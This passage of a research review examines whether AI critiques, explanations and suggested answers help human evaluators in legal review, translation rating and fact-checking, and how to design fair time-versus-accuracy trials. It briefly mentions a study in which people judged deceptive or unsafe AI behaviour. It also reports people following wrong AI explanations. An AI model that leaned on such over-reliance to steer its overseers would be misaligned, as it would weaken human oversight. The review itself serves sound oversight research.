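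Debate experiments by Michael and colleagues in 2023 and Khan and colleagues in 2024 had more success than the 2022 experiments on reading comprehension. But Recchia and colleagues point out that both experiments compared debate with advice from a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time. It is easier to improve on such an adviser than on a model's honest best answer. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which a method of assisting human judges did better than showing them a modern model's answer and explanation.

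### Judging with newer models

Two 2026 studies gave people possible answers instead of critiques. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) selected questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident and showed people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The model alone scored 37.7% on the same 122 questions, less than one question below the people it assisted.

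Most of the improvement came from accepting good suggestions. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the model's own answer was right and by 5.3 points (not statistically significant) when it was wrong. Some participants also fixated on the first suggestion and discounted the second, even when the second was correct.

Shi and colleagues found a worse pattern in a much larger set of 3,957 questions, many of which asked people to spot deceptive or unsafe behaviour by an AI. One kind of help showed people three possible answers in random order, and the other split the question into smaller parts, which the AI had usually already answered. The majority answer from three unassisted people was right on 62.5% of the questions, compared with 61.7% with the list of answers and 64.5% with the smaller parts. But on questions that the AI got wrong, human accuracy fell from about 37% to 21% with the list and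 from 36% to 22% with the smaller parts.

Giving people a list of three answers seldom made them less dependent on the AI's first choice, even though the researchers hid which answer that was. On a set of questions about lying by AI systems, when the AI's first choice was wrong but another answer on the list was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time. The explanations may have made the wrong answer more convincing, or people may have been drawn to it for the same reasons that the AI ranked it first.

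Shi and colleagues also recorded how long each answer took, and found that substantial increases in time did not consistently bring higher accuracy. Their comparison is observational, so differences between the groups of raters could explain some of this result. Still, it fits the results from GPT-4's research suggestions. Assistance can give people more to read and do without improving their verdicts.

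Practice can also make assistance unnecessary. In one experiment, Jain and colleagues found that raters improved over time until AI assistance no longer helped them. The raters may have become more skilled or more motivated.

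## Trials in law, translation and fact-checking that recorded both outcomes

In much professional review, the evaluator first has to find the relevant facts in a long document, whereas a multiple-choice question already states the possible answers. Several trials of such review recorded both time and accuracy. Most are only indirect evidence about critiques, because the AI recommended a verdict or supplied evidence instead of writing critiques.

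### Checking debt cases for a court

If a person sued over a debt does not respond, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, which grants the claim without a trial. Court staff first check that the paperwork meets the legal requirements. Worledge and colleagues tested an AI assistant for this check with 66 law students. They trained the students for 80 minutes, then randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. For each case, the students decided whether the file, which averaged about 55 pages, met seven requirements. They had ten minutes but could submit earlier.

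The assistant ran on GPT-4.1. For each requirement, it showed a recommendation ("Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied"), a short explanation, and quotations linked to the highlighted page of the file. Its output was a recommendation rather than a critique because it covered every requirement, including those with nothing wrong.

Across 204 case reviews in each group, assisted students were on average 5.3 percentage points more accurate and spent 12.8 seconds (25.9%) less on each requirement. That works out to about 49 seconds per requirement without help and 37 with it, or 5.8 and 4.3 minutes per case, so the average review ended well before the time limit. Since the assisted students spent less time, greater caution can't explain their higher accuracy.

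| Requirement | Unassisted accuracy | Assisted accuracy | AI alone | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, recent enough to sue | 78% | 88% | 87% | 34% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 94% | 30% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 89% | 31% |
| Chain of owners of the debt | 88% | 93% | 92% | 18% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 96% | 7% |
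| Sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 98% | 30% |
| Request consistent with the original complaint | 90% | 91% | 93% | 24% |

Only the first three gains in accuracy are statistically significant. For each of these requirements, the reviewer must find a specific fact in many pages of evidence and compare it with the complaint. The sworn declaration also takes searching, but students were already 97% accurate on it, so the assistant mainly saved time. Proof of agreement is usually in one known place, and the chain of owners takes more reasoning. The time savings on these last two requirements could be due to chance.

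Accuracy barely changes in the last row because assisted students missed fewer inconsistencies but raised more false alarms. The published precision and recall imply that unassisted students missed 7 of 18 inconsistencies and raised 13 false alarms, while assisted students missed 1 and raised 18 false alarms. These inconsistencies would reduce what the debtor has to pay, so a court might consider the change a large improvement.

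On the other requirements, the assistant mostly prevented false alarms. Across all seven requirements, false alarms fell from about 145 to about 75, while missed defects fell from 22 of 89 to 14. A likely reason is that a reviewer who can't find the page proving a date concludes that the proof is missing, and a link to the page corrects the mistake. These reviewers needed to see that the evidence was there, which a list of possible flaws would not have shown them.

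Accuracy alone is a poor measure when defects are this rare. Marking every requirement "Satisfied" would have given 94% accuracy, the same as the assisted students achieved and higher than the unassisted students' 88%, but would have caught no defects.

When the trial's ten minutes ran out, the website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied. This automatic answer was usually right, so running out of time probably raised the accuracy of the slower, unassisted group slightly, although it would also have made them miss defects.

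The AI alone was about 93% accurate on average, so the students could have made most of their gain by accepting every recommendation. Assisted students did better than the AI on six of the seven requirements, but only by one to three points, and Worledge and colleagues do not claim that the advantage is statistically significant. The students caught most of the AI's mistakes but still made errors on about 6% of requirements. That figure would have been less than 4% if they had also accepted all the AI's correct recommendations.

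More time might have made unassisted reviewers just as accurate. Trained research assistants established the correct answers by checking the same kind of files, spending an average of 14 minutes on each. Two of them working independently agreed on about 95% of requirements, which implies that each was right about 97% of the time if their mistakes were unrelated. They had more practice than the students and may have made some of the same mistakes. Still, this suggests that the AI assistant helped students become as accurate in four minutes as careful people could be alone in 14.

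Worledge and colleagues point out that a time limit closer to the four minutes the court's own attorneys spend might stop unassisted reviewers from checking thoroughly. That would increase the assistant's advantage in catching defects. At four minutes, the average assisted student would have been nearly finished, while the average unassisted student would have had almost two minutes of work left. The shorter limit would also reduce the measured time saving. If everyone worked until the limit, the saving would disappear, and the same assistant could appear to improve only accuracy.

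### Translations with the errors already marked

In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) tested help that was closer to a critique. Professional translators rated English-to-German translations in segments of about 18 words. They marked each error as minor or major, then scored the segment from 0 to 100. In the assisted version, a system that used GPT-4 had already marked possible errors, without explaining them. Translators could delete or change these marks and add their own.

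| | Unassisted | Assisted | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per segment | 58 | 52 | |
| Errors marked per segment | 0.45 | 1.63 | 1.51 |
| Seconds per marked error | 71 | 31 | |
| Average score | 81.8 | 76.7 | |
| Correlation with expert ratings | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.42 |

Time per segment fell by only 10%, while time per marked error fell by more than half. (The 71 seconds must come from a different kind of average, since 58 divided by 0.45 is 129.) The saving per error therefore comes mostly from the larger number of marks, and it is worth little if the extra marks are wrong.

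When the AI had marked exactly one error in a segment, translators deleted the mark 28% of the time, so they were not accepting the marks blindly. The researchers also put errors into some translations, such as changing "again yesterday" to "squirrels are never", and left them unmarked. Translators with AI assistance marked these errors 71% of the time, and those without it 56%. So the AI's marks did not stop people from looking elsewhere, at least for errors this absurd.

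The same test suggests that unassisted translators noticed more errors than they marked. They gave the damaged version a lower score 86% of the time but marked the damage only 56% of the time. Some of the increase from 0.45 to 1.63 marks may therefore have come from assisted translators marking more of the errors they noticed, rather than noticing more errors.

*MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on whether AI-marked errors are real. At Google, professional translators who regularly do this work revised existing marks without knowing where they came from. They deleted AI marks only slightly more often than marks from another professional (29% versus 25% on Chinese-to-English translations, and 25% versus 21% on English-to-German ones).

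Raters also kept some false marks. Riley and colleagues marked randomly chosen words as major errors, and raters left 13% of these marks unchanged in one language pair and 25% in the other. One rater left 79% unchanged. If raters missed the AI's false marks at similar rates, and never deleted a correct mark, about 35% of the AI's marks were false. At that rate, the AI in the 2024 trial marked about one real error per segment, more than twice as many as the unassisted translators marked in total.

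But those translators probably marked far fewer errors than people can find. Both experiments used English-to-German translations from the same 2023 competition, and one of the two AI systems in the Google experiment was also used in the earlier trial. Working alone, the professionals at Google marked 2.7 times as many errors as the AI systems did. When they later revised their own marks, they added another 30% to 41%. A second look therefore improved the quality of their work even without AI.

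Riley and colleagues measured quality against the best available standard, marks that people had made and then revised without AI. Raters who started from AI marks came closer to this standard than raters who started from nothing, without a second round of human work. They also took 12% less time on Chinese-to-English translations and 2% less on English-to-German. The gain was mainly in accuracy, for about the same time, as in OpenAI's 2022 experiment on summaries.

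In the 2024 trial, the AI's marks alone matched expert ratings better than the assisted translators' scores did. The comparison may favour the AI, because its ratings and the experts' both came from counting marked errors, while the translators chose a score directly. The AI's marks may also have influenced the translators' scores. The assisted translators and the AI both ranked GPT-4 as the best translation system, and Zouhar and colleagues warn that the method favours systems that use the same model that marks the errors.

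The AI could save more time by choosing which segments people read than by showing them its error marks, which saved only 10%. It found no errors in about 24% of segments, and translators added none in 88% of those. Skipping every segment in which the AI found no errors would have saved almost a quarter of the work and changed the relative ranking of only one pair of translation systems.

In *QE4PE* (2025), translators corrected the text instead of rating it. The effect of highlighted errors on speed and quality depended on the subject area, the language and how fast the editor worked. Highlights made by people helped little more than automatic ones, so more accurate highlights may not be enough to make editors faster.

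### Fact-checking with explanations or evidence

AI can save more time in fact-checking than in translation rating, because a fact-checker has to look for evidence that a translation rater already has on the screen. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 online workers to judge claims that other people had written to mislead readers. Some workers saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs selected by software, as a stand-in for web search. Others saw a short explanation, including a verdict, that GPT-3.5 had written from the same paragraphs. The workers had no time limit.

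Workers with the explanation took 1.01 minutes per claim, compared with 2.53 for those with the paragraphs. Workers who saw only the claim were 59% accurate. Accuracy was almost the same with the explanation (74%) as with the paragraphs (73%), but the explanations changed which claims workers got right.

| Material shown | Accuracy when the AI's explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
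|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| AI explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and AI explanation | 87% | 43% |
| AI arguments for both verdicts | 73% | 56% |

People spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they apparently did not notice when they needed to be more careful. Many said the explanation was convincing or that they knew nothing about the topic. Xu, Han and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Role of Large Language Models in Crowdsourcing Misinformation Assessment* that wrong AI labels also misled online workers, although they were less confident when they made such mistakes.

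Showing people arguments for both verdicts removed this over-reliance but also most of the benefit of a correct explanation. With both the paragraphs and an explanation, people took 2.7 minutes, slightly longer than with the paragraphs alone, and were not significantly more accurate.

GPT-3.5's own verdicts were right 78% of the time, so accepting them without human review was both the fastest and the most accurate method. People could also have been more accurate with the source paragraphs. Ten paragraphs total about 1,900 words, which take eight minutes to read at 240 words a minute, but workers spent two and a half minutes. The experiment shows that explanations saved time compared with skimming the sources, but it didn't measure how accurate a careful reader of those sources would have been.

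Jain and colleagues tested which parts of an AI fact-check make people more accurate. Their AI searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence level. On 1,918 sentences from Google's Gemini, it was 87.7% accurate, compared with 75.1% for an individual person. But it was only 60.5% accurate on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, so the researchers tested people on those.

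Raters without AI help could do their own research online, and scored 67.3%. Those who also saw the AI's search results and selected quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict, scored 73.3%. This was the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. It raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI got right and didn't lower it on those the AI got wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to about 85% on sentences the AI got right but significantly lowered it on those the AI got wrong, so the overall gain disappeared.

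Every form of help made raters slower. Two results make it less likely that raters were more accurate with the quotations just because they worked longer. Raters who saw search results without selected quotations took the longest but scored only 68.7%. When the researchers offered a bonus for accuracy, unassisted raters slowed down but improved only to 68.9%, which could be chance. With the bonus, however, the advantage of the quotations shrank to 3.5 points and was no longer statistically significant.

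With practice, these raters eventually no longer needed help, and their accuracy improved about as much as it had with the quotations. In a later round, raters from the same pool scored 74.1% on the low-confidence sentences without help, and seeing the full output with the AI's confidence level lowered this to 70.0%. So the quotations had helped less practised raters do about as well as experienced ones, but had not given them an accuracy that people could not reach without help.

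People were again most useful when they did only some of the work. Accuracy was 89.3% when the AI judged the sentences it was confident about and people judged the rest by majority vote. With the quotations it was 91.3%, but some of those raters had taken part in earlier rounds, so practice may have contributed.

### Correcting a suggested answer

When an AI proposes an answer, the evaluator's job is to notice if it is wrong. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Bias in the Loop* with 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves to control the errors. The experiment shows which mistakes people catch, but it can't show whether suggestions saved time or improved accuracy, because nobody did the task without one.

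Workers caught 82% of errors in which the figure itself was garbled, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. Like the fact-checkers, they spent nearly the same time on correct and incorrect suggestions (55 and 54 seconds).

Half of the workers had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected the suggestion, and they rejected fewer suggestions as a result. They let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures, so accuracy hardly changed (68%, compared with 66% for the others). Evaluators who must write a justification before dismissing an AI critique might respond similarly.

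A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no difference, and neither did seeing three wrong suggestions at the start instead of three correct ones. But people who were generally sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate, although they also rejected more correct suggestions.

### Which tasks save time and which improve accuracy

AI help most clearly saves time when the task involves searching. The court assistant cut the time by at least 30% on all four requirements that meant looking through many pages, and GPT-3.5's explanations cut fact-checking time by 60%. Accuracy also improves if people often fail to find what they are looking for, as they did with payment dates but not with sworn declarations. More searching could produce the same improvement, so a higher score on such a task is weak evidence that AI help raises the best accuracy people can reach.

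AI help saves evaluators time only if it replaces work they would otherwise do. The law students could go straight to the cited page, and workers given only GPT-3.5's explanation did not see the paragraphs. The raters at Google, who took longer, could still do their own research and had extra material to read, with warnings that it might be misleading. Workers given both the paragraphs and the explanation saved no time.

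How hard a critique is to check affects both the time it saves and the accuracy it adds. A link to a highlighted sentence takes seconds to check, but developers in a study by Tufano and colleagues spent so long understanding and checking comments on code that even a perfect list of flaws did not make them faster. If a check takes knowledge that the evaluator lacks, as with the reporting rules for emissions, spending more time on it may not help. A critique that states the relevant rule could then make higher accuracy possible, but only if the evaluator can tell that the rule is correct.

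Accuracy also depends on how often the AI is right. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, correct explanations raised accuracy by 8 points compared with the paragraphs, while incorrect ones lowered it by 19. If p is the share of explanations that are correct, the average gain in points is 8p − 19(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above about 70%. GPT-3.5's explanations were correct 78% of the time, not far above that threshold.

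A current model would probably be right more often than GPT-3.5. If it were right on 95% of such claims and people responded to it in the same way, they would be about 84% accurate with its explanations, about seven points more than with the paragraphs. They would be about 11 points less accurate than the AI alone, compared with a gap of only four points for the workers assisted by GPT-3.5.

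## How to compare assisted and unassisted evaluators fairly

Most trials so far measured each group of evaluators at a single amount of time. To tell whether critiques save time or raise the maximum accuracy evaluators can reach, researchers have to plan the comparison before collecting data, starting by defining what counts as time.

### Choose the clock

The most useful measure is the evaluator's working time per item, from opening it to submitting a verdict. Time per flaw and time per correct verdict both mix speed with accuracy. In OpenAI's 2022 experiment, for example, time per flaw fell only because evaluators listed more flaws in the same time. Time per correct verdict can even make careless evaluators look better than careful ones. With two equally likely answers, someone who guesses every ten seconds averages one correct verdict every twenty seconds, which no careful evaluator can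 match.

Time spent reading critiques counts toward the total human time, because the evaluator would otherwise have spent it on the work itself. Waiting for the AI counts only if the evaluator has nothing else to do. A company that generates critiques overnight loses no human time, but an evaluator who watches a progress bar for 40 seconds per item loses those 40 seconds. Any time a colleague has to spend checking the critiques or verdicts counts too.

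The average time per verdict should include wrong verdicts as well as correct ones, because an employer pays for the time spent on both. This differs from psychology, where researchers often average only the times of correct responses.

The software can also affect how long a review takes. In capsule endoscopy, a patient swallows a small camera and a doctor reviews the video. *AI-Assisted Double-Headed Capsule Endoscopy* recorded doctors' active review time and capped playback at ten frames per second. The AI software removed many redundant images, so doctors could finish sooner even if they looked at each remaining image for just as long. This does save time, but a critique that leaves the whole document in place would not save time in this way.

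Researchers need a rule for handling breaks that they set before seeing the results and apply to both groups. Software can stop the clock when an evaluator switches to another window, but the evaluator may be searching for evidence there. Discarding all times over an hour removes lunch breaks, but it also removes the occasional long search prompted by a puzzling critique. Publishing the results both with and without the excluded times is safer.

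Both the average and the median review time are useful. If nine reviews take ten minutes each and one takes 110, the median is ten minutes but the average is twenty, and the employer pays for 200 minutes in total.

### Decide when evaluators stop

A self-paced study shows what critiques do when people work as they normally would, but it gives only one point on each group's curve.

A shared time limit gives a matched-time comparison, in which both groups spend the same time on each item, only if it is short enough to stop people before they would have stopped themselves. Such a limit shows the difference in accuracy at that time and hides any time savings, as Worledge and colleagues noted about their own trial.

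Time limits can also change how people work before they run out. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks, reports evidence of this in AI agents. The model Opus often stopped after about an hour on an aircraft design task with a four-hour limit. People may react differently, but someone with five minutes to review a contract will probably skim it, while someone with forty may still be reading the definitions after five. Accuracy under a five-minute limit is therefore not the same as accuracy five minutes into a longer review.

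Assigning different time limits to different evaluators comes closest to measuring the whole curve of performance against time. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, had 393 online workers read seven documents about a water pollution case and write an essay on whether a city should accept the polluter's offer. People had averaged 20 minutes in a pilot without a limit, so the researchers gave some participants 10 minutes and others 30. They randomly decided who could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o.

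With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot throughout scored 3.49 points on average, compared with 2.75 for those without it. With 30 minutes, the averages were 4.71 with the chatbot and 5.76 without it. Neither gap is statistically significant on its own, but the effect of chatbot access depended significantly on the time available. A researcher who tested only one time limit would have seen a hint of benefit or harm, depending on the limit.

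The essays suggest why the order reversed. With 20 more minutes, people without the chatbot made about two more valid arguments. People who had it throughout added almost none beyond those the chatbot had given them. This resembles a critique that speeds people up but lowers the best result they can reach, although writing an essay is a different task from judging someone else's work.

Time may also change how readily people follow the AI, but earlier experiments found opposite effects. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a study of emergency medical services, cites findings that people follow AI advice less blindly if they have enough time after seeing it. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes an experiment in which people with more time were more likely to abandon their first decision for the AI's. Either effect could raise or lower accuracy, depending on how often the AI was right.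 A trial with several time limits should therefore report accuracy separately for items the AI got right and items it got wrong.

A pilot without a time limit can help in choosing which limits to test. If unassisted evaluators typically stop after about ten minutes, limits of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40 minutes would show both where accuracy rises with time and where it levels off. Evaluators also need a reason to use the extra time, which the online workers in Parrish and colleagues' study lacked. Hourly pay or a compulsory second pass would make the long limits more informative.

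### Repeated answers from one evaluator

It is more efficient to ask each evaluator for a verdict on the same item after 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40 minutes. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design to compare AI agents with people who had entered programming contests. The contests score every submitted program, so one long session yields many points on a curve of score over time. In one contest, two AI agents improved quickly but stopped improving much within their multi-day runs. The ten best human contestants kept improving for days and overtook them, so a comparison at a single time could have put either side ahead, depending on the time chosen.

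The contest clock also ran while people slept, so their progress per working hour looks slower than it was. The ten best contestants are not typical, so the result does not show that an average programmer would overtake the agents.

When measuring how much each agent improved, Liu and colleagues left out comparisons between two points in the same session. They used the best score so far, which can never fall, so these comparisons would always have shown progress or a tie. A contestant can keep their best program, but an evaluator can't pick out their best verdict because they don't know which one was right. Researchers should therefore use the verdict the evaluator held at each time, even if it was worse than an earlier one.

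Asking evaluators for repeated answers can also cause anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a first judgement. An evaluator who wrote "correct" after two minutes may spend the next eight defending it. To measure this, the researcher can give a separate group a ten-minute limit and ask for only one verdict. If this group is more accurate than the repeated-answer group was at ten minutes, answering early probably made the repeated-answer group less accurate.

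Many medical studies use a simple version of this design, in which doctors read a case alone and then again with AI. *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities* had six radiologists read each chest X-ray this way and did not statistically control for repeated exposure or reading order. In such a study, some of any improvement may come from reading the case a second time. A control group that reads every case twice without AI would show how much improvement comes from rereading.

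### Assign critiques to people or to items

A researcher can give critiques to only some evaluators, or switch them on and off from item to item for each evaluator. *On the Utility of Integrated Speed-Accuracy Measures when Speed-Accuracy Trade-off is Present* (Vandierendonck, 2021) recommends mixing conditions at random so that people can't settle on a different level of caution for each. This works less well with critiques, because evaluators can see whether an item has any and adjust their caution accordingly.

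Switching also lets critiques affect how evaluators judge the unassisted items. Evaluators who have come to expect a list of flaws may search less carefully without one, which makes critiques look more helpful than they are. Evaluators may also learn from earlier critiques what to look for and do better on the next unassisted item, which makes critiques look less helpful. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of decision aids and found that only 51 dealt with changes in people's behaviour over repeated use.

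In one proposed design, some people always have an aid such as AI critiques, some never do, and the rest gain or lose it at staggered times. Suppose critiques raise accuracy by six points when people first use them, but the gain shrinks by four points as people get used to them. The lasting gain is then two points, and a one-afternoon trial would overstate it. Testing people after they lose the aid shows whether using it has weakened or improved their own skills. In simulations, the design removed bias but made the estimates noisier, so it needs more evaluators.

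### Choose the comparison groups

| Compare assisted evaluators with | To find out whether |
|---|---|
| Unassisted evaluators, same time | critiques help at that amount of time |
| Unassisted evaluators, extra time | the same people would have got there alone |
| Several unassisted evaluators, equal cost | hiring more people would help as much |
| The AI alone | the human adds anything |

Studies leave out the unassisted group with extra time more often than any other group, but they need it to support the claim that critiques raise the accuracy ceiling. If the assisted group works for ten minutes, this group might work for twenty or forty.

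To compare evaluators at equal cost, researchers have to price both people's time and computing. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of research skill, does this by plotting people and AI models against total spending. It counts $119 an hour for human experts and $2.50 an hour for graphics processors, plus the fees for AI models. At those rates, a critique that costs 50 cents to generate costs as much as about 15 seconds of an expert's time. Matching costs is therefore almost the same as matching time for AI critiques, though it was not for the human-written critiques that Wen and colleagues tested. A second evaluator costs far more than an AI critique, so critiques that do as well as a second evaluator are better value even if they don't raise the highest accuracy evaluators can reach.

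The rule for combining two evaluators' judgements also affects the comparison. Suppose each evaluator independently catches 60% of flawed items and wrongly rejects 10% of sound ones. If a rejection by either is enough, together they catch 84% but wrongly reject 19%. If both have to reject an item, they catch 36% and wrongly reject 1%. Researchers should choose the rule in advance, because choosing it afterwards could make a second evaluator look better or worse than the critiques.

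The AI alone should judge the same items with the same material, including its own critiques. If its verdict depends on a cut-off, such as rejecting any answer with a critique rated above a certain severity, the researcher should set that cut-off using other items.

### Establish the right answers without the critic

If the AI that writes the critiques also helps decide which flaws are real, both it and the people who follow it will look more accurate than they are. Researchers can avoid this by planting flaws, running tests on code, or asking experts who work slowly and never see the critiques. In *AI-Assisted Brain Tumor MRI Reporting and Treatment-Planning Segmentation*, three physicians outside the group of test readers agreed on the correct findings in advance.

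Past decisions are a poor substitute for independent checks when scoring evaluators. Worledge and colleagues took a random sample of 92 debt cases in which a creditor had asked for a default judgment. The court had granted every request, although six cases had defects that should have prevented it. A study that treated the court's decisions as correct would have marked reviewers wrong for catching those defects.

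An answer key is more reliable when it draws on several experts instead of one. In that study, two trained assistants agreed on the date of the debtor's last payment in 88% of cases. If their mistakes were independent, each was wrong in about 6% of cases. The researchers used the majority answer of three, which would be wrong in about 1%. The true improvement is probably smaller, since a confusing file is likely to mislead more than one person. Errors in the answer key matter most when evaluators' accuracy is already close to perfect, because they can hide the last few points of a real gain.

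The test items must include some without flaws, or an evaluator could score 100% by rejecting everything. They must also include enough with flaws to test whether evaluators miss them. No case in that trial violated the rules on sworn declarations or on proof that the debtor had agreed to the debt, so the results on those two requirements show only that the assistant reduced false alarms. Nobody knows whether it would have led students to overlook a missing declaration.

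Precision, the share of rejected items that are actually flawed, depends on the mix of flawed and sound items. An evaluator who catches 80% of flawed items and wrongly rejects 10% of sound ones has a precision of 89% if half the items are flawed, but only 30% if one in twenty is. The catch rate and the false rejection rate are easier to carry over from a trial to real work, although evaluators may change how suspicious they are when flaws become rare.

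Some items should also have wrong critiques. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine doctors on two sets of brain scans, one with four false alarms by the AI and the other with six. To build trust in the AI, the researchers first showed the doctors five examples in which it was right. Such an introduction may increase over-reliance, so studies should report it.

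### Compare the curves

With results at several limits, the researcher can fit the equation for the time–accuracy curve to each group. The vertical distance between the curves is the gain in accuracy at a given time. The horizontal distance is the time saved at a given accuracy. For the invented pointer and knowledge critiques from the earlier example, the curves give these times in minutes:

| Accuracy to reach | Unassisted | Pointer critique | Knowledge critique |
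|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 6.5 | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| 75% | 10.0 | 5.5 | 6.9 |
| 79% | 18.0 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 85% | never | never | 12.4 |

Up to 79%, both critiques save time. Only the knowledge critique makes 85% possible.

Time savings are hard to measure when accuracy is near its ceiling. The unassisted evaluator needs 14.5 minutes to reach 78% accuracy but 18 minutes to reach 79%, so it is better to report time savings where unassisted accuracy is still rising steeply.

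To test whether critiques raise the accuracy ceiling, the researcher can fit the curves once with a shared ceiling and once with separate ones. If the shared ceiling fits about as well, the trial provides no evidence that critiques raise it. The conclusion should also hold with a different equation, such as one in which the log odds of a correct answer keep rising with time. If it does not, it is safest to report only accuracy at the longest time limit and whether unassisted evaluators were still improving between the two longest limits.

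### Why adjusting for time in a regression can mislead

When researchers have only self-paced data, adjusting for time in a regression may not reliably estimate the effect of critiques among evaluators who took equally long. The adjustment assumes that time is unrelated to anything else that affects accuracy, but Vandierendonck notes that people are usually both slower and less accurate on difficult tasks.

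Suppose half the items are easy and half are hard. Unassisted evaluators spend 4 minutes on each easy item and get 90% right, and spend 12 minutes on each hard item and get 60% right. Critiques halve both times and leave accuracy unchanged, so their only benefit is saving time. But in a standard regression that adjusts for time, each extra minute is associated with a 4.5-point drop in accuracy. Assisted evaluators are 4 minutes faster on average, so their predicted accuracy is 18 points higher than that of unassisted evaluators. Their actual accuracy is the same, so the estimated effect of critiques is an 18-point drop in accuracy.

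Adjusting for difficulty would fix this invented example, but in real data nobody knows exactly how hard each item was for each person. Confidence causes a similar problem. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), an experiment on diagnosis with AI support, longer decisions in the lower-stakes group were associated with lower odds of correctly following the AI and higher odds of correctly trusting one's own judgement. Extra time may have made people more independent, or people who already disagreed with the AI may have taken longer. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by assigning time limits and analysing each evaluator by the limit they received, even if they finished early.

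### What combined scores hide

Psychologists sometimes combine speed and accuracy into one number. The inverse efficiency score divides the average time of correct responses by the share of responses that are correct. The rate-correct score is the number of correct responses per unit of time. The balanced integration score converts accuracy and time into standard deviations from the sample average, then subtracts time from accuracy.

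The table applies them to four points from the invented curves, assuming right and wrong verdicts take equally long. The balanced score is calculated as if these four rows were the whole sample.

| Evaluator | Time | Accuracy | Inverse efficiency (lower is better) | Correct per hour | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted, rushed | 2 min | 55.4% | 3.6 | 16.6 | −0.4 |
| Unassisted | 10 min | 75.0% | 13.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
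| Pointer critique | 5 min | 73.9% | 6.8 | 8.9 | 0.6 |
| Knowledge critique | 20 min | 88.9% | 22.5 | 2.7 | −0.2 |

Inverse efficiency and the rate-correct score rank the knowledge critique last and the rushed evaluator first, even though the rushed evaluator is barely more accurate than chance. The balanced score sensibly ranks the rushed evaluator last, but it still ranks an unassisted evaluator at 75% above an assisted one whose accuracy no unassisted evaluator could reach.

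*Telephone Games* (Liesefeld, Christie and Janczyk, 2026) traces the history of the inverse efficiency score. It reports that the 1983 book researchers often cite for the score used the formula only as an illustration, and that nobody had validated it for its current uses. In simulations, the score mostly followed average time and differed between groups that differed only in caution. An earlier review advised against using it when accuracy is below 90%, which would rule it out for most of the trials of AI assistance.

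Liesefeld and colleagues prefer the balanced score, which two of them devised. It was less sensitive to caution in their simulations. In Vandierendonck's simulations, all the combined scores changed with caution under realistic models of how people trade speed for accuracy. He also points out that the balanced score always averages zero within a sample, so it can't be compared across studies.

An organisation that needs a single number can set its own prices for time and errors. If a minute costs $1 and a wrong verdict costs $50, the evaluator with the pointer critique is the cheapest of the four, at about $18 per item including the expected cost of errors. If a wrong verdict costs $200, the evaluator with the knowledge critique is cheapest, at about $42. Unlike the psychologists' scores, this calculation makes the value of accuracy explicit, so a reader who disagrees with it can change it.

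### How many judgements a trial needs

Measuring whole curves is expensive. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of items a comparison needs. At the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, it comes to:

n = 7.85 × V / δ²

Here δ is the difference to detect, and V is the variance of the difference between the two verdicts on an item. If the judgements are independent and the accuracies are 80% and 85%, δ is 0.05 and V is 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.15, or 0.2875, so each group needs about 900 judgements. Testing both groups at five time limits takes about 9,000 judgements. With limits of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40 minutes, that is up to 2,310 hours, which would cost about $275,000 at the expert salary in *TasteVal*.

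Five separate tests also raise the chance of a false positive. If critiques had no effect and the tests were independent, at least one would be significant 23% of the time. It is better to name one main comparison in advance, such as accuracy at the longest limit, and use the other limits to see how accuracy changes with time. With 900 judgements per group at 40 minutes and 200 at each shorter limit, the total falls to 3,400 judgements, but the hours fall only to about 1,450 because the 40-minute reviews take up most of the time.

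The comparison needs fewer items if both groups judge the same ones. Some items are hard for everyone, and a paired comparison removes that source of noise by looking only at items on which either the assisted or the unassisted verdict is right, but not both. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives the range for the share of such items. If accuracy is 80% without critiques and 85% with them, the share runs from 5%, if critiques correct some verdicts and spoil none, to 29%, if the two verdicts are unrelated.

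| Items used | One verdict right, the other wrong | Items needed | Judgements, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, unpaired | | 900 per group | 1,800 |
| All, paired | 29% | 900 | 1,800 |
| All, paired | 15% | 460 | 920 |
| All, paired | 10% | 310 | 620 |
| Hard only, unpaired | | 240 per group | 480 |
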